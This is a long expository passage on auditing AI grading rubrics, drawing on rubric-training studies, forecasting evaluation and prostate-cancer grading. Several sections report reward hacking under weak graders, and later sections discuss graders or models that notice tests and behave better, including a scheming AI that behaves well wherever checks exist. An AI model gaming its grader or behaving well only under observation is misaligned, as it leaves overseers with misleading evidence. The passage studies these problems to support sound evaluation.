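RACE improves results in more subjects than EvoLM does, although it scores slightly below the untrained rubrics on GPQA and ZebraLogic. Chen and colleagues ran RACE three times but took the figures for the other methods from earlier publications, and differences in testing can change scores a lot. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, Li and colleagues reported 37.7 per cent for EvoLM, while Chen and colleagues' reproduction scored 77.6 per cent when they graded only the final answer, without the reasoning before it.

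The evidence that RACE's rubrics are better for judging correctness is weaker. With the small judge, their average accuracy across the four JudgeBench subjects was 35.0 per cent, compared with 32.2 for Chen and colleagues' reproduction of EvoLM. But Li and colleagues had reported 44.4 for EvoLM with the same judge model. The gap between the two teams' EvoLM results is about four times the gap between RACE and the reproduction. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, RACE scored 62.2 and EvoLM 57.9.

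RACE's criteria also became more specific. Between steps 50 and 700, the share of criteria that were short labels fell from 20.9 to 9.9 per cent, and the share with specific values rose from 10.1 to 18.0 per cent. Its final rubric for the rectangle problem has five criteria. One includes 144, and the other four cover the equations, the method, why a square is best and how clearly the solution proceeds. The reproduced EvoLM rubric for the same problem requires only the correct value, without mentioning 144. This kind of training can therefore produce a single dominant criterion, but it doesn't have to.

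### Agreement with a frozen check

In *EvoRubric*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended questions in medicine, writing and science. For each question, the model writes eight answers, reads them, and then writes four sets of new criteria. A set earns more reward if its criteria distinguish between the eight answers and if its scores correlate with those from the other sets. The method keeps selected criteria for the next time the question comes up and drops them once every answer satisfies them. A fixed set of basic criteria applies throughout.

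All four sets come from the same model and can share a mistake, so Guan and colleagues also use a frozen copy of the model from before training to check each criterion for factual errors, unsupported requirements and repetition. Separation and agreement can still favour a false criterion that sounds reasonable, but only if the frozen copy also fails to detect the error.

The researchers measured the effect of this check by training a model without it. Three annotators examined the criteria that remained at the end of training for 20 medical questions. Without the check, 75 of 192 criteria (39 per cent) were invalid, including 30 that conflicted with the facts. With it, 8 of 157 (5 per cent) were invalid, including 4 that conflicted with the facts. The model trained without the check scored 47.8 on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, down from 49.3 before training. But its HealthBench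 score rose from 34.2 to 43.1, so a team that tested only on HealthBench would have had little reason to suspect the criteria.

The full version of EvoRubric averaged 56.3 across five benchmarks, about three points more than the best comparable method. A different AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the responses using each benchmark's own criteria. People also compared responses to 50 medical questions without knowing which system had produced them. Against a system whose criteria came from GPT-4.1, EvoRubric won 68 per cent of the comparisons on conciseness and lost 14 per cent. On factual correctness, it won 42 per cent and lost 44 per cent. On overall quality, it won 48 per cent and lost 38 per cent, a difference of 24 wins to 19 that could easily be chance. The changing standard seems to have made the answers more concise and relevant, but there is no sign that it made them more accurate.

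### Comparing rubrics with a human reference

*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests its revised rubrics against human judgement. It studies AI agents that work from a library of "skills", documents that describe how to carry out a recurring job and sometimes include scripts. The rubrics cover whether an agent chooses the right skills, follows their steps, combines them in the right order and checks its result. One model reads some recorded attempts and proposes small changes to a rubric. The system then tests each change on other attempts and accepts it only if the rubric improves on a set of quality measures without breaking any fixed rules. The system revises the rubrics before the training run, so it doesn't have to keep adjusting them to a model that is still learning.

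Zhu and colleagues compared the first and final rubrics on 50 test cases from ten families of tasks. Human annotators had prepared a reference for each case, listing the correct skills, the essential steps and their order. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared both rubrics with the reference and was told to ignore whether the agent had passed the task's automatic test. Coverage of the essential points rose from 71.6 to 83.7 per cent. Agreement with the reference on whether to accept an attempt rose from 82 to 96 per cent (41 to 48 cases). That gain is significant by McNemar's exact test if the final rubric misjudged at most one case that the first had judged correctly, though cases from the same family are not fully independent.

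The researchers left out pass and fail because an agent can choose the wrong skill, struggle, and still pass by trial and error. A rubric can be right to give such an attempt a low score, since it measures the procedure rather than the result. The human reference is a better ground truth for judging procedure, but it can show only that the rubric matches the annotators' idea of good procedure. Test results had some influence earlier, because consistency between the rubric and the automatic test was one of the quality measures for accepting a change.

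Zhu and colleagues also tested whether good procedure, as the rubrics define it, helps agents pass. They trained two small models only on recorded attempts that had passed the automatic test, then measured how many new tasks the models completed. In two of the conditions, the attempts also needed a rubric score of at least 0.95.

| Training attempts | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 14% |
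| Passed the test | 6% | 18% |
| Passed, and met the first rubric | 16% | 28% |
| Passed, and met the revised rubric | 24% | 32% |

This is a better test of the revision than the comparison with the reference alone, because the final measure doesn't depend on the rubric or the annotators. The result supports the revised rubric only weakly. If the percentages refer to the same 50 test cases, as they appear to, the revision accounts for four more completed tasks for the smaller model and two more for the larger.

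### Gains under the rubric and gains without it

When the model and the rubric change together, a rising score has several possible causes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) simplified the problem by keeping the rubrics fixed and training only the answering model. Reward hacking means raising a score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models from different developers graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but their scores weren't used in training.

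At checkpoints 25 steps apart, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to mark as met. They calculated

exploitation rate = weight of the new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits.

With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. By the end, the panel unanimously rejected most of the credit behind the model's apparent gains. With the stronger grader, the rate stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. The panel isn't ground truth, but HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern. The model trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

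The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. The grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The most common single error, at 33 per cent, was accepting one half of a criterion that required two things. This is a concern for EvoLM, which learns to put several requirements into each criterion and uses a much smaller grader than GPT-OSS-120B. Nobody has measured EvoLM's exploitation rate, but longer criteria contain more requirements that a grader can miss.

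The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This likelihood rises as the model absorbs the rubric's requirements. It closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak grader's scores kept rising to the end of the run, or nearly to the end. The measure can suggest when to stop training, but it can't show that the rubric's requirements were good.

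A better grader doesn't fix a fault in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had strong judges compare the original model with the one trained under the stronger grader. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria that require an answer to mention something, while factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality declined. The researchers suggest that the model learned to write longer answers with more claims, which satisfy more criteria but also create more chances for error, though their evidence for this is correlational.

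EvoRubric's human comparison had nearly the opposite result, with gains in conciseness and relevance but more losses than wins on completeness. One plausible reason is that EvoRubric subtracts points for excessive length, whereas every criterion in Mahmoud and colleagues' datasets had a positive weight, so a model could not lose points by writing more.

The judges without a rubric may have their own biases, such as favoring short answers, so their preference for the original model doesn't prove that it was better. Their verdict on factual correctness is the easiest part to test, by looking up the claims that appear only in the trained model's answers.

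## Outcomes that arrive later: resolved forecasts and patient survival

Auditors can check a program or a factual claim as soon as it is written. They can't check a forecast until the event happens or the deadline passes, and they may wait years to learn whether a doctor graded a tumour correctly. The delay has an advantage, because if graders record their verdicts before the outcome exists, nobody can leak it to them and no model can have memorised it.

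To audit a standard for judging forecasts, graders apply the old and new versions to the same forecasts while the questions are still open. If the forecasters have explained their reasoning, a rubric can cover that too. Once the questions resolve, the auditors calculate each forecast's Brier score (the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome) and check which version led graders to favor the more accurate forecasts.

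### Why one outcome says little

Suppose the old standard rates a 60 per cent forecast of some event higher than a 70 per cent forecast, and the new standard does the reverse. If the event happens, the 70 per cent forecast gets the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.16. But this is hardly any evidence that 70 per cent was the better forecast. The event would have happened six times in ten even if 60 per cent had been exactly right, so it is only 7/6 times as likely under the 70 per cent forecast.

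Now suppose 70 per cent is right. On questions like this one, the new standard's choice scores better by 0.07 in 70 per cent of cases and worse by 0.13 in the other 30 per cent. Its average advantage is 0.01, while the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The number of independent questions needed to detect an advantage is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / δ)²,

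where δ is the average difference in Brier score and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 set the same 5 per cent level and 80 per cent chance of detection as in the earlier formula for accuracy. The example would take about 660 questions. For a difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the formula gives 7.84 × 100 = 784, and halving the difference to 0.01 would raise that to 3,136.

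*The forecasting proficiency test* gives a much lower figure, estimating that it takes about 100 questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one. It is a newsletter article by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. With a standard deviation of 0.20, 100 questions can detect a difference of about 0.056. An outstanding forecaster may well beat an ordinary one by that much, but two versions of a rubric will probably differ by less.

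These numbers assume that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of m, and the differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises from 784 questions to about 2,200.

Forecasting tests also reward gambling when many questions depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who answers many questions in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster averages over the two possible results of the presidential election. One who treats a single result as certain will do very badly or very well, and so has a better chance of finishing first. Auditors who test standards on questions from a single period could therefore prefer whichever standard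 happened to favour the winning gamble. The paper recommends several separate periods with different starting dates, so that the same election is unknown in only one of them.

### Which reasoning goes with accuracy

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked for features of written reasoning that accurate forecasters share. One question in their data was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another pointed out that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. The second forecaster used a comparison class, a set of similar cases that suggests how often such an event happens.

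The researchers used software to measure how far each rationale relied on comparison classes and to score its dialectical and elaborative complexity. Dialectical complexity means weighing conflicting views, with many uses of "however", while elaborative complexity means adding reasons for the same conclusion, with many uses of "moreover". They averaged each forecaster's scores and compared the averages with the forecaster's accuracy, adjusted for question difficulty.

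Among 485 forecasters in a 2019 tournament, accuracy correlated at 0.20 with dialectical complexity and 0.18 with comparison classes, but only 0.11 with elaborative complexity and 0.12 with word count. In the Good Judgment Project's data from 2010 to 2015, the correlations were 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for dialectical complexity. A rubric that stopped rewarding extra supporting arguments and started rewarding fair treatment of opposing ones would therefore probably be a refinement, at least for geopolitical questions.

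It would still be a poor guide to any single forecast. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy, even after averaging over many rationales. How a grader detects a feature also matters. In the project's fourth year, forecasters ticked a box to say whether they had used a comparison class. These reports had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the software's scores.

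In the fourth year, the organisers also tested what happens when forecasters know the standard. They told some forecasters that they would be judged on how well their rationales followed a checklist of good practice, which began with comparison classes. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that this raised accuracy by 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for working in a team. It also lengthened the average rationale by about 21 words, more than training or teamwork did. All three conditions increased the use of comparison classes by about the same small amount. The forecasters who were told about the checklist therefore produced the feature it rewarded without gaining much of the accuracy that usually went with it.

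### Scoring forecasters against each other

Some forecasting questions never resolve. If a government does not adopt a policy, nobody can observe how many lives the policy would have saved. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed rewarding forecasters on such questions for predicting the median forecast of a separate group with a strong record. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully has a reason to research it too.

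Because this standard rewards agreement, Karger and colleagues first tested it on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including vaccinations, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. A second competed to match a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. A control group received prizes by lottery. The researchers then measured everyone's forecasting error on a scale where zero is the control group's average and lower is better.

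| Group | Median error, best estimates | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two scoring methods did equally well on the forecasters' best estimates. They differed somewhat when the researchers included the forecasters' estimates of how low or high each quantity might go, and chance would produce a difference that large about 3 per cent of the time. Both methods beat the control group on both measures.

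The large number of participants only partly makes up for the small number of questions, several of which were about the pandemic. The experiment also had a safeguard that real use would lack. The superforecasters were competing for a prize based on the outcomes, so anyone trying to match them was indirectly trying to predict those outcomes.

In the second study, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated in the summer of 2020 how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Most of these questions had no answer, and the teams tried to match each other's estimates. They ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83.

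The teams also forecast total deaths under no new policy, which can be compared with what happened. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams may still have ranked the policies well, because an error in the total can cancel out when one forecast is subtracted from another. Later research also found that limits on large gatherings did comparatively little. It gave weaker support to their choice of a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, though the orders governments imposed were often less strict.

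Reciprocal scoring is also open to manipulation, since everyone can win by submitting the same low-effort guess. Karger and colleagues argue that this won't happen if forecasters know that at least one of them will research the question carefully and expect such research to lead everyone to the same answer. A forecaster with private information still has a reason to leave it out if the other team is unlikely to have it. Of the 19 participants who completed a survey, seven said their reported forecasts had sometimes differed from their true beliefs, by about 15 per cent on average.

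### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

Forecasts about the distant future resolve too late to be useful. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they discussed threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI for four months. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much. Accuracy on short-run questions might have shown whose judgement to trust.

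By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of each risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore give no reason to trust either the pessimists or the optimists more.

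They don't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run judgement, because the accuracy scores may have measured skill poorly. Noise in a score reduces its correlation with anything else:

measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill. If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.15, about the smallest that 169 people could distinguish from zero. There are signs that the scores were noisy. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

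Averaging over subjects may also have hidden differences. On four measures of AI progress, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. On two climate technologies, the superforecasters came closer. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024; the superforecasters' median forecast for that year was $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Someone who always expected slow change would have lost points on AI and gained them on climate technology. An audit of AI questions alone would have favoured the experts, but four questions that all depended on the same rapid progress are a very small sample.

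Reciprocal scoring rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's views. The institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the participants who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Auditors who used reciprocal scoring as a substitute for accuracy would therefore have favoured the optimists, whereas the questions resolved so far favour neither side.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030, but some much older forecasts have already resolved. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes in national borders. A long record in one subject may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy in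 another.

### Testing AI forecasters on the past

Researchers who can't wait for outcomes often use backtesting. They give an AI system information from before some past date and ask it about later events whose outcomes the researchers already know. This removes the main advantage of forecasts, because the answer already exists and can reach the system in several ways.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A system tested in 2025 can infer from the date that the answer is no, since a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one dataset and 10 per cent in another had similar clues. Questions written afterwards from news reports can be even easier to guess, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one such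 set, simple classifiers exceeded 80 per cent accuracy.

Search engines can also reveal later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages dated before 2020, the top results concerned American politics, although that date became politically important only in 2021. Some pages were misdated. Others did predate 2020, but the search engine may have ranked them highly because its rankings reflected later data.

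A model can also have information about events after its official cutoff date. One version of GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly gave the date of that month's meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, although it may have guessed from earlier reports. They suggest testing only on events after the model's release or, less safely, on events at least a few months after its stated cutoff. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that hiding the dates is not enough, because the model may still have learned the outcome in training.

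These leaks matter even when people wrote the forecasts and the AI system only grades them. A grader that has memorized the outcome can give high marks to whatever reasoning led to it, and, as with leaked solutions to programming tasks, the newer grader is more likely to benefit. Running the comparison with and without the suspect model may not show whether a leak affected the result, since *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) finds that a macroeconomic series contains too little data for such a test. It is safer to collect both graders' verdicts on questions that are still open and wait for the outcomes.

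An AI forecaster can also copy human forecasts, which are often public long before a question resolves. It may then match human accuracy without any forecasting ability of its own. Paleka and colleagues propose giving every system the human forecasts and measuring how much each one improves on them.

The scoring rule can also distort the comparison. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are close to coin tosses and 50 about rare events that happen 5 per cent of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the other questions has an average Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows only how often the rare events happen, but does moderately better than chance on the other questions, gets about 0.10. The second forecaster scores better, even if the rare events are disasters and the other questions are about football matches. Auditors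 who care about rare events should therefore report results on them separately.

Good calibration is not enough either. If 100 cardinals are eligible to become pope, giving each a 1 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the favourites from the rest.

### The grading of prostate cancer

Doctors have been changing grading standards and tracking the consequences for much longer than AI developers have. After a biopsy or an operation for prostate cancer, a pathologist examines the tissue and assigns a Gleason score, which adds the grades of the two main growth patterns. A score of 3 + 4 means pattern 3 is more common than the more aggressive pattern 4. Pathologists revised the rules in 2005, and *Oncological outcomes in an Australian cohort* reports that many tumours moved into higher grades as a result. In *Race, tumor location, and disease progression among low‐risk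 prostate cancer patients*, a pathologist regraded tissue under the 2014 rules and moved 200 patients (36 per cent) from a score of 6 to a higher score.

A shift like this can make the patients in every grade look healthier. In a hypothetical set of 150 patients, 60 have a 5 per cent chance of their cancer returning, 40 have a 20 per cent chance, and 50 have a 50 per cent chance. The old standard puts the first two groups in the low grade. One revision moves the middle group into the high grade, and another gives it its own grade.

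| Standard | Low grade | Middle grade | High grade | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 11 of 100 return (11%) | – | 25 of 50 return (50%) | 0.74 |
| Middle group moved up | 3 of 60 (5%) | – | 33 of 90 (37%) | 0.71 |
| Middle group separate | 3 of 60 (5%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 0.78 |

When the middle group moves up, the rate of recurrence falls in both grades because the low grade loses its riskiest patients and the high grade gains patients whose risk is below its average. The cancer still returns in the same 36 patients. Doctors call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the comedian's joke that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race* (Nittala, Mundra and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a major source of bias in comparisons with earlier patients. In this example, the revised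 standard has a lower AUROC because it is slightly worse at separating the patients whose cancer returns from the others.

The same illusion could occur with AI-written programs. If a new rubric moves borderline programs from "good" to "poor", the share of working programs can rise in both categories even if the programs haven't changed and the new rubric is no better than the old one.

The second revision is a refinement because it separates patients whose outcomes differ. A later reform of prostate grading did something similar by replacing the broad categories of 6 or less, 7, and 8 to 10 with five grade groups, which separate 3 + 4 from 4 + 3 and 8 from the higher scores. *Grading of prostatic adenocarcinoma* describes a test of the new groups at five institutions on 20,845 patients who had had their prostates removed. From the lowest group to the highest, an estimated 96, 88, 63, 48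 and 26 per cent of patients had no recurrence after five years. The old category of 7 had combined the groups with 88 and 63 per cent. The new groups predicted the cancer's progress better than the old categories did, which a change of labels alone could not have achieved.

A smaller study lets us separate the effect of the finer categories from that of the changed rules. *Prognostic Value of the New Prostate Cancer International Society of Urological Pathology* classifies the same 145 recurrences after surgery under the former Gleason scores and the new grade groups. Recurrence in the lowest grade fell from 9.2 per cent under the former scores to 5.9 per cent under the new groups. The published counts give an AUROC of about 0.73 for the former scores in three broad categories, and about 0.76 for both systems when the former scores are also divided into five. Nearly all the improvement in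 this study therefore comes from the finer division rather than the changed rules for assigning grades.

The new grouping did not rank patients perfectly by recurrence. Cancer returned in 53.7 per cent of group 3 but only 42.9 per cent of group 4, although the groups are small enough for chance to explain the reversal.

Researchers have since tested further revisions in the same way. In *Alternative prostate cancer grading systems*, pathologists graded tissue from 1,064 patients under the current grade groups and two alternatives. The study compared the systems by c-index, the probability that, of two patients, the one with the worse grade has a recurrence sooner. One alternative with five categories reclassified 49.8 per cent of patients but raised the c-index only from 0.718 to 0.723. Using the same system's continuous score instead of categories raised it to 0.743.

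All the patients in these three comparisons had surgery whatever their grade, which helps keep the outcome independent of the standard. That independence is harder to preserve once doctors act on the grades. Most patients in the lowest group can now have regular monitoring instead of immediate treatment, so a later audit would have to compare patients who received the same care. Otherwise, a difference in outcomes between two grades could come from a difference in treatment.

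## Arguments for and against carrying the result over to fuzzy tasks

Pathologists could test their grades because each cancer eventually returned or did not. Many of the tasks for which people want better graders never produce an outcome like that. Suppose the team that revised its rubric for AI-written programs also uses its AI grader to assess reports that interpret experiments, with much the same criteria. In the audit, standard B was right about 85 per cent of the programs and the old standard about 75 per cent. The reports have no answer key, so the team would like to infer from the programs that B is better for reports too. The inference runs as follows:

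1. The new standard is more accurate than the old one on checkable tasks.
2. The gain comes from something that the fuzzy tasks also need.
3. The grader works in the same way where nobody can check it.
4. Therefore the new standard is also more accurate on the fuzzy tasks.

The audit supports the opening claim, at least for answers like those it covered. But it gives little evidence about where the gain came from or how the grader behaves on other kinds of answers, and the conclusion depends on both.

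The conclusion also assumes that a verdict on a report can be right or wrong, even if nobody can show which. That is reasonable when judging whether an experiment supports a claim, but less so when judging whether a report is interesting enough to publish, because the two standards may simply reflect different preferences.

### What produced the gain

Standard B may do better because a new criterion requires the grader to find the evidence for each claim before accepting it, which matters as much for reports as for programs. Or the new criterion may require the grader to check how each function handles empty input, which catches many broken programs but has no counterpart in a report. Either criterion could raise accuracy to 85 per cent.

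The auditors can narrow down the cause by removing the new criteria one at a time and regrading the programs. Some causes can't carry over to fuzzy tasks. EvoLM's trained rubric for the rectangle problem included the answer, 144, and a rubric for a fuzzy task can't do that reliably if nobody knows the answer. Part of the gain in Shen and colleagues' experiment may also have come from borrowed solutions.

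Even a general skill may not help on every task. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike writes that his team at the AI company Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing on them for much of 2025. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning didn't help. If so, a standard that works better on programs because it makes the grader reason more carefully wouldn't improve grading on those tasks. It might still help on other fuzzy tasks, because the tasks that are easiest to label may be the ones people can judge at a glance, and those would be a poor guide to the rest.

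### Whether the grader works the same way unchecked

An AI grader may have learned to judge programs from test results and to judge reports from human approval. If so, it might trace errors when grading programs but reward whatever people find convincing when grading reports, even if it applies the same rubric to both.

Some people expect training on checkable tasks to produce good judgement in general, and models already perform well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think this performance is weak evidence. People can judge writing fairly reliably, so models can learn it directly from human feedback or from training on similar tasks. Success on such tasks doesn't show that a skill carries over to tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

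A grader might also recognise an audit and take more care during it. Leike describes a related problem in tests for misbehaviour. His team found that a set of training data made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice that it was being tested. After they removed the data, the final model noticed tests less often and also behaved better. He concludes that such awareness has some effect, but a fairly minor one. This evidence comes from models being tested, and it may not hold for graders.

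Auditors can reduce the risk by mixing audit answers into ordinary work so that a grader can't pick out the audited programs, though it can still tell a program from a report. A worse possibility, raised by the philosopher Carlsmith in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals could deliberately behave well wherever people can check it. The checks would then be misleading evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. He therefore treats detecting such systems as an especially important part of deciding how far to trust an AI system.

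### When a gain carries over exactly

Under certain conditions, the auditors could calculate the gain on reports from the gain on programs. Let x stand for everything about an answer that affects either standard's verdict, and let g(x) be the gain in accuracy on answers with features x. Let p(x) be the share of such answers in the audit and q(x) their share in the fuzzy work. The gain in the audit is the sum of p(x) × g(x). If g(x) is the same in both kinds of work, the gain on the fuzzy tasks is

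Σ q(x) × g(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × g(x).

The right-hand side is the audit result with each answer weighted by q(x) / p(x), so answers that are more common in the fuzzy work than in the audit count for more.

For a simplified example, suppose that only the length of the argument matters:

| Type of answer | Gain in accuracy | Share of audit | Share of fuzzy work | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
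| Short argument | +14 points | 80% | 25% | 0.31 |
| Long argument | −6 points | 20% | 75% | 3.75 |

The gain in the audit is 0.8 × 14 − 0.2 × 6 = 10 points. On the fuzzy tasks it is 0.25 × 14 − 0.75 × 6 = −1 point. The new standard is therefore a refinement for the programs but slightly worse than the old one for the reports, although it treats each type of answer the same way in both.

The calculation is valid only if an answer with given features is as likely to be right in a report as in a program. This could easily be false. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones come with an account of how the writer checked them. If half the programs are right, one with such an account has a 73 per cent chance of being right. But if writers of reports can give a convincing account without checking anything, 80 per cent of wrong reports might have one too.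 A report with an account would then have only a 50 per cent chance of being right, and a criterion that rewards the account would be useless.

Each type of fuzzy answer must also have a counterpart among the checkable ones. If a type never appears in the audit, p(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. Suppose the fuzzy work consists of 60 per cent short arguments, 20 per cent long ones and 20 per cent proposals for new research, which have no parallel among the programs. The two kinds of argument together contribute 7.2 points to the gain. The proposals could contribute from −20 to +20, so the total gain could be anywhere from −12.8 to +27.2 points.

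The team can partly check coverage by comparing the features of reports and programs, but it can't check how features relate to correctness without knowing which reports are right. Collecting more unlabelled reports doesn't help, because any set of reports is compatible with many patterns of right and wrong.

Meeting either of the two conditions also makes the other harder to meet. If x includes every word of the question and the answer, the relation to correctness can hardly differ, since the same answer to the same question is either right or wrong wherever it appears. But then no report matches anything in the audit. If x includes only the length, the audit covers every report, but nobody would expect long programs and long reports to be right equally often. The auditors have to choose a description between these extremes, which requires judging which similarities matter.

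### Different graders with the same audit result

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains how poor coverage can mislead even people who follow good testing practice. Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on this test. They compare this to having more unknowns than equations, as in x + y = 10, where 5 and 5 is a solution but so is 9 and 1.

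Models that score about equally on held-out data may behave very differently on other data. Researchers trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting point of training. These models had similar scores on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe particular kinds of behaviour. The researchers found this in every application they studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

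With underspecification, a model that uses the right features can do as well as one that doesn't, but nothing in the training process favors it. Misleading training data cause a different problem. In one case that D'Amour and colleagues cite, a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The marks did predict the diagnosis in the training data, so every model trained to do well on those data would tend to use them.

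Suppose two graders trained from different seeds both reach 85 per cent on the programs. One accepts a claim if the evidence supports it, and the other if there is plenty of evidence. The audit can't tell them apart if well-supported programs nearly always have plenty of evidence and poorly supported ones have little. Reports with long lists of irrelevant references would reveal the difference, but nobody has labels for those. Even on checkable tasks, the separately written rubrics in Gerek and colleagues' experiments were about equally accurate overall but misjudged different patches.

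A team can look for this problem by training several graders that do equally well in the audit and comparing their verdicts on the same reports. If two graders disagree on 30 per cent of the reports, at least one is wrong on each of those reports, so their average error rate must be at least 15 per cent. Agreement is less informative, because the graders may rely on the same shortcut.

The team could also run the stress tests described by D'Amour and colleagues on graders. One kind breaks the results down by group, for example by the subject or length of the answer. Another uses data that differ from the training data in some known way. The contrastive test is the most useful for fuzzy tasks. It makes a specific change to an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. For example, the team could add irrelevant references to a report and see whether its grade rises. They don't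 need to know whether the report is right, only that the added references don't improve it. A failure would reveal a fault that the audit missed, but a grader that passes could still have faults that nobody thought to test for.

### Calibrating an instrument on a substitute signal

Physicists face the same problem when they test an instrument on a known signal and then use it to look for an unknown one. In 1969 Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves with a large aluminium bar that should vibrate when a wave passes. He reported about seven signals a day, far more than cosmologists thought plausible, and six other experiments found none.

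The sociologist Harry Collins used this dispute in his book *Changing Order* (1985) to describe what he called the experimenters' regress. As Feiten summarises the argument in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, physicists need a good detector to learn whether the waves reach Earth. They can tell that a detector is good only if it gives the correct result, but they don't know the correct result until they know whether the waves reach Earth.

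Calibration seems to offer a solution to this problem. Some of Weber's critics sent electrostatic pulses of known strength into their detectors and eventually persuaded him to do the same. The tests suggested that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. Collins replied that calibration works only if the substitute signal affects the detector in nearly the same way as the real one. One researcher doubted that it did, because the pulse acted on one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave would act on all of it. He tried to calibrate his own detector with a small rotating bar instead. Collins writes that Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had rejected the electrostatic test.

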